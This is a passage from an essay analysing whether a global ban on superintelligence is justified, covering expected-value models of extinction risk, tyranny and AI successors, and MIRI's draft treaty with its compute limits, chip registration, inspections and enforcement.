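Infinite wealth makes little difference when γ is 2 or more. At 2, Jones's figures imply that the average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the greatest possible well-being, so even infinite consumption could add little. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses higher values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance of existential risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Longer lives can justify more risk because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. With γ at 2, a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be unacceptable for a singularity that only made people rich, but acceptable for one that also doubled their lifespans.

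Caring more about the future can make the society in this model more or less cautious, depending on whether AI extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity at γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI has no effect on lifespans, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if it halves the death rate. It rises in the second case because the gains from longer lives add up over all future generations. But the choice in this model is between AI now and no AI ever. A society that waited 50 years for a safer system could still give longer lives to nearly all of those generations, so this result counts against a permanent ban but hardly against a temporary one. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until researchers have reduced the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model, and a correction in August 2025 showed that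 pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Singularity enthusiasts would probably object most to the ceiling on well-being. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the value of longer life and greater mental powers need not level off as the value of money does. If life after a Singularity could be a hundred times as good as life now, survival with today's abilities and lifespans would preserve only 1 per cent of what the future could be worth. A permanent ban would then make sense only if the risk without it were above 99 per cent. A temporary ban would sacrifice far less, which may be why the enthusiasts who have endorsed a ban all want it to end.

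How much a ban would give up also depends on what less powerful AI can do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre claims that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below superhuman level. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed hard limits on computation to keep AI from advancing much beyond the systems of that time, which current ones have long since overtaken. Aguirre's claim about benefits is plausible for designing drugs or diagnosing cancer, but more doubtful for ending ageing, the benefit that would matter most to many transhumanists.

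### What is best for people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much more. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

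His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by 1,400, is more than 40, which means a risk of death below 97 per cent. If the technology only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. Like Jones's gamble, this compares an immediate launch with no launch, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait ten years.

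Bostrom therefore adds the possibility that safety research reduces the risk over time. Each year of waiting saves some people from an AI disaster but lets others die before the launch. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, his formula implies that it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes a little over nine years, while if it starts at 10 per cent, there is no reason to wait. A 19 per cent chance of killing everybody would appal anyone who counts future generations, so the case for a long ban depends heavily on counting them.

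This basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which is what a constant death rate requires if the average person has 40 years left. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 per cent risk, which is still high but would justify waiting several years longer.

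Among Bostrom's other refinements, discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens the best delay, as does an aversion to gambling with one's life. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good shortens it. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he often recommends pausing at that stage, for only months or a few years. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. A breakthrough against ageing that did not require superintelligence would change the best delay for nearly everyone. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people could be confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years.

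The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejected the paper's overall direction, and in *Full speed ahead* he called AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic, commenting on the paper's LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, feared that people would quote it as a general endorsement of speed even though it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one. That seems a fair defence of the exercise. Living people also want things besides their own survival, and many would accept a shorter life to give their grandchildren a better chance. Bostrom suggests that concern for elderly parents roughly cancels this out, but that does not account for people who simply want humanity to continue.

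### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Max More compared Bill Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, and the same complaint applies to *Astronomical Waste*. If the future could contain 10<sup>23</sup> people, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. Anyone who could describe a vast enough disaster could then justify almost any policy, including bans on technologies that are almost certainly harmless. Bostrom accepted this kind of multiplication in 2003, writing that a 1 per cent chance of an astronomically large good "could still be astronomical".

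People who think the danger from AI is around 10 per cent can support a ban without relying on tiny probabilities, because most people already take precautions against far smaller risks. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would need to appeal to the astronomical stakes to justify a ban. Those stakes would also give great weight to even a tiny chance that a ban might backfire.

### A ban that ends in tyranny

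Whoever enforces a worldwide ban could keep that power after the ban is no longer needed. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, explains that this would end human potential almost as completely as extinction. Permanent tyranny is therefore itself an existential risk and belongs in *q*.

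Even a modest chance that enforcement leads to permanent tyranny can reverse the result. Suppose that the risk from AI is 10 per cent without a ban (*p*) and 6 per cent with one, and that the delay lowers the ban's score by 1 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is 3 per cent, the ban is still slightly better than no ban, at 0.903 against 0.900. If the chance is 4 per cent, the ban scores 0.893 and is worse than no ban.

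Repression might also increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule produces some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence of how common this is, but some victims of a brutal regime would plausibly want revenge.

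Supporters of a ban can answer that superintelligence also threatens freedom. A government with an obedient superintelligence would not need informers or a large secret police, so the chance of tyranny should be included in *p* as well as *q*. Supporters can also choose a ban that requires little power over ordinary people. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is far less intrusive than watching everyone all the time, which Bostrom imagined might be necessary if people could make nuclear bombs at home. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban that tries to control personal computers or private research, or one that gives a single body indefinite power to decide when the ban ends.

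### Which minds count as intelligent life

The argument so far has treated human extinction as the loss of intelligent life, but a superintelligence that killed everybody would itself be intelligent and might go on to fill the galaxy with science and machinery. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not to human beings. An AI built on Earth would plausibly count as Earth-originating and intelligent, though it is less clear whether it would be alive. Hugo de Garis's Cosmists, who would accept humans being replaced by better minds, could then agree that the loss of intelligent life would justify a ban but deny that AI threatens intelligent life.

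Successors reduce the benefit of a ban even for someone who thinks they would be worth less than people. Let *k* be the share of the future's value that they would preserve on average. The effective risks become *p*(1 − *k*) and *q*(1 − *k*). If *k* is 60 per cent, the 10 per cent risk falls to 4 per cent and the 8 per cent risk falls to 3.2 per cent. The ban that was justified earlier no longer is, because the expected value is 0.958 with it and 0.960 without it.

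One reason to set *k* near zero is that intelligence may not bring consciousness. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) recalls Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised consciousness away. Aguirre thinks an extremely capable AI probably would not need sentience, and he guesses there is a 90 per cent chance that making AI sentient would require new or poorly understood techniques. If nobody is there to enjoy the science and machinery, it is hard to see what good they would be. But nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so a confident value of zero is hard to defend. A conscious successor could also lead a miserable life, which would make *k* negative and strengthen the case for a ban.

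The argument therefore needs another premise about which minds matter. If only human beings and their descendants matter, human extinction is a total loss whatever replaces them. Someone who thinks any conscious being with a good life matters would have to estimate how likely AI successors are to be conscious and have good lives. If only intelligence matters, a ban makes sense only to prevent disasters that would destroy the machines too.

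This choice is connected to the earlier one about future generations. People who care only about those now alive can ignore AI successors, since a flourishing machine civilisation would not benefit anyone it had killed, but they also have the strongest reason to hurry. Those who count all future lives can accept a long delay but find it harder to dismiss successors. Bostrom's largest estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, 10<sup>38</sup> lives lost per century of delay, counts simulated human minds running on computers. Anyone who relies on that figure accepts that such minds can matter, and so cannot exclude an AI merely because it is a machine. To exclude it, they would have to argue that an AI that displaced humanity would probably feel nothing or live badly.

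## What a global ban on superintelligence would have to control

A global ban would have to control the computer chips, training runs and research that developers need to build a superintelligence, because none exists yet to inspect. Most enthusiasts who endorse a ban leave these details to others. MIRI worked them out in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what governments could agree to.

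A ban is one of four kinds of global solution that Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Green (2019) describe in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. The others are using the first superintelligence to stop anyone from building another, having many AIs police one another, and making people part of AI. Goertzel's AI nanny resembles the plan to have one AI stop the rest, and Kurzweil hopes people will merge with AI. These alternatives all depend on advanced AI behaving well, whereas a ban needs governments to cooperate, perhaps for decades.

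### What counts as superintelligence

MIRI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not use this definition, because the only sure test would be to build the system. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, enforcement would depend almost entirely on those limits, and a company could break the ban with a model that nobody believes to be superintelligent.

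The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress has a similar definition. It covers systems that could destroy or disempower humanity, and also any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). That phrase does not specify which abilities or whose, so a court might decide that it covers an AI already on sale.

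### Limits on training

MIRI's limits apply to training compute.

| Operations in the training run | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | Nothing |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer reports the run in advance, shows inspectors the code and data, and uses only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
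| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup>, if the run modifies a model older than the agreement | A ban |

The main limit is deliberately lower than the amount of training compute leading developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not recall them, but governments could try to stop people from making them much more capable. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but it settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

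Anthony Aguirre's earlier proposal would limit the computation developers use to run AI as well as to train it. MIRI's draft would mostly let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that those of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. MIRI warns that once a model is dangerous to run, governments would need much more invasive controls. Aguirre's limits would better prepare governments for that situation, but they would also require monitoring ordinary use of AI. He would use security features in the hardware to verify the limits, whereas MIRI doubts that current chips are secure enough and would send inspectors.

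### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Every cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Member countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Private companies could keep their data centres and continue serving customers with old models.

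MIRI chose a threshold of 16 H100s because a cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Very few individuals own that many. Such small clusters would be hard to find, though. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and expects serious difficulty below 100.

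New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies supply most of the memory that AI chips need. In 2003 Bill Hibbard proposed enforcement through chip factories, and the industry is now concentrated enough to make this realistic. China is developing its own supply chain, so the plan would work much better with China as a member.

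### Why a fixed limit becomes looser

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model that once took 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI used an older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how many operations a developer would have needed at the start to match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> later on.

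| Years after the limit takes effect | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is still up to a hundred times MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. But if efficiency kept rising sixfold a year for a little over two and a half years, a run at that limit could then match an earlier run of 10<sup>26</sup>.

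The disclosure also matters for detecting training runs. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 13,000 H100s for three months, which intelligence agencies could probably notice. After another year of sixfold gains, an equally capable model would need about 2,200 chips, and after two years about 360. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called Anthropic's statement really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have taken more compute. His correction is fair, but the compute needed for a given capability is still falling.

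Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but to keep pace with sixfold annual gains in efficiency they would have to divide it by six every year. It would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> in about two and a half years, and anyone with 16 unregistered H100s could then break it in a week. Lowering the limit would work for long only if efficiency also improved more slowly, which is why MIRI would restrict research too. If the restrictions cut the annual gain to 20 per cent, the limit would take 25 years to fall to 10<sup>22</sup>.

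Nobody knows how much such restrictions would slow progress. The sixfold estimate comes from a period when companies were hiring thousands of researchers and buying huge numbers of chips for experiments. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that taking away the big clusters would slow efficiency gains. But MIRI also warns of sudden jumps, citing an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

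MIRI's voting rules make the problem worse. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that must act by consensus. In an emergency, the agreement's technical director could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could block approval, and the old limit would then keep getting looser without anyone voting for it. A limit that fell automatically each year unless the Council agreed to stop it would be safer.

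Another approach is to limit a measure of the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. More efficient training would not loosen such a limit, but Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) also found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If a limit took two years to negotiate, every leading company might already have passed it.

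### Restricting research

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites, since both would make training easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal.

MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people may be critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Monitoring a few thousand specialists is feasible but more intrusive than counting chips, and the number of people with the relevant skills would grow if the field came to depend less on expensive hardware.

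The boundary between legal and illegal work would also be hard to draw, because the same research can make AI both safer and more useful. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers began largely as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. If a ban is supposed to gain time for safety research, regulators who forbid too much would waste that time by blocking the research itself. If they forbid too little, developers could keep advancing AI by labelling the work as safety research.

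There is legal precedent for restricting dangerous information, but it is unsettled. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

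### Checking that countries comply

Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train large models. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that report on their own use would need less supervision, but MIRI expects it would take two to five years to make them secure against governments.

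Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes a system for verifying a slowdown rather than a ban. Companies would log everything their chips do and publish how much computing power goes to improving AI. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown, but a ban allows less error. If a company with a million H100s left 6 per cent of its computing power unaccounted for, those 60,000 chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under five hours.

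Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved by consensus, the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. MIRI relies on spying and whistleblowers to make up for the limits of inspections, and would have members offer asylum to people who report violations. These methods might well expose a project with hundreds of staff, but a team of five would be much harder to find.

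### Responding to violations and ending the ban

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use force against a project, even in a country that had never joined. They would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop. They could not annex territory, and the Council would review their actions.

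MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to a response to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how early a threatened state may act. A government outside the agreement would have no reason to accept that exceeding the agreement's limit is an attack. MIRI replies that clear rules deter violations and make force harder to abuse. This is plausible among members, but not very reassuring if the outsider has nuclear weapons.

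The draft leaves the conditions for lifting the ban open to debate. Its suggestions include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then proceed. The preamble of another draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a similar condition that the international community must first be confident that people can control the technology.

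The ban could last longer than Singularity enthusiasts who accept only a temporary one would want. The Council would review the agreement every three years but could amend it only by consensus, so one member could keep the ban in force after everyone else was satisfied. The ban could also end too early. MIRI acknowledges that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

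### Countries that refuse and governments that gain power

In 2025 MIRI estimated that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so the two countries would have to recruit or restrain everyone else. MIRI would reserve AI chips and chip-making equipment for members of the agreement, which is a strong incentive to join while so few companies can make them.

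Other countries would have good reason to hesitate, because amendments would take effect once the Executive Council agreed. India or Brazil could be bound by rules it had never voted for. A larger Council would be fairer, but each new member would also have a veto.

MIRI accepts that governments could abuse a system that monitors computers and researchers. It mainly answers that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reason to stop such a company, but it does not justify every power in the draft. Independent courts and published inspection rules would be useful safeguards whichever danger is greater.

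### What arms control can and cannot show

Past treaties contain versions of nearly every mechanism in the draft. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like one on training compute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the great powers already had, and they scrapped dozens of warships. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, which shows that an agreement can start well and still not last.

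Nuclear inspectors use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor sites worldwide, which shows that governments will admit foreign inspectors to sensitive facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Most people would call the treaty a partial success. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, partial success would not be enough, though a ban that delayed the first one by twenty years could still be valuable. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a sixth every year.

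Chemical weapons are a closer parallel in that many of their ingredients have peaceful uses. Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 declared production facilities. But governments had come to see limited military value in these weapons, whereas many governments expect AI to make them richer and stronger. The clearest warning is the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. MIRI itself says that precedents show a mechanism is feasible but don't show that it will work.

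### Where governments stand in late 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, which goes further than what any Singularity advocate who has endorsed a ban has proposed. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of several leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The Democrats have since won control of Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill. A treaty that gives the United States a founding seat is also out of reach for now without his support.

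In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Both bills are national, so neither could stop development in other countries, although either might make it easier for its country to join a treaty later.

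World leaders at the United Nations called in September for pacing and coordination. Aguirre welcomed the call in a *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, but said that the situation required practical solutions. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) also urged rapid work on international regulation. Governments have been slow to agree even on narrower rules. Also in September, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on weapons that choose their own targets (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).
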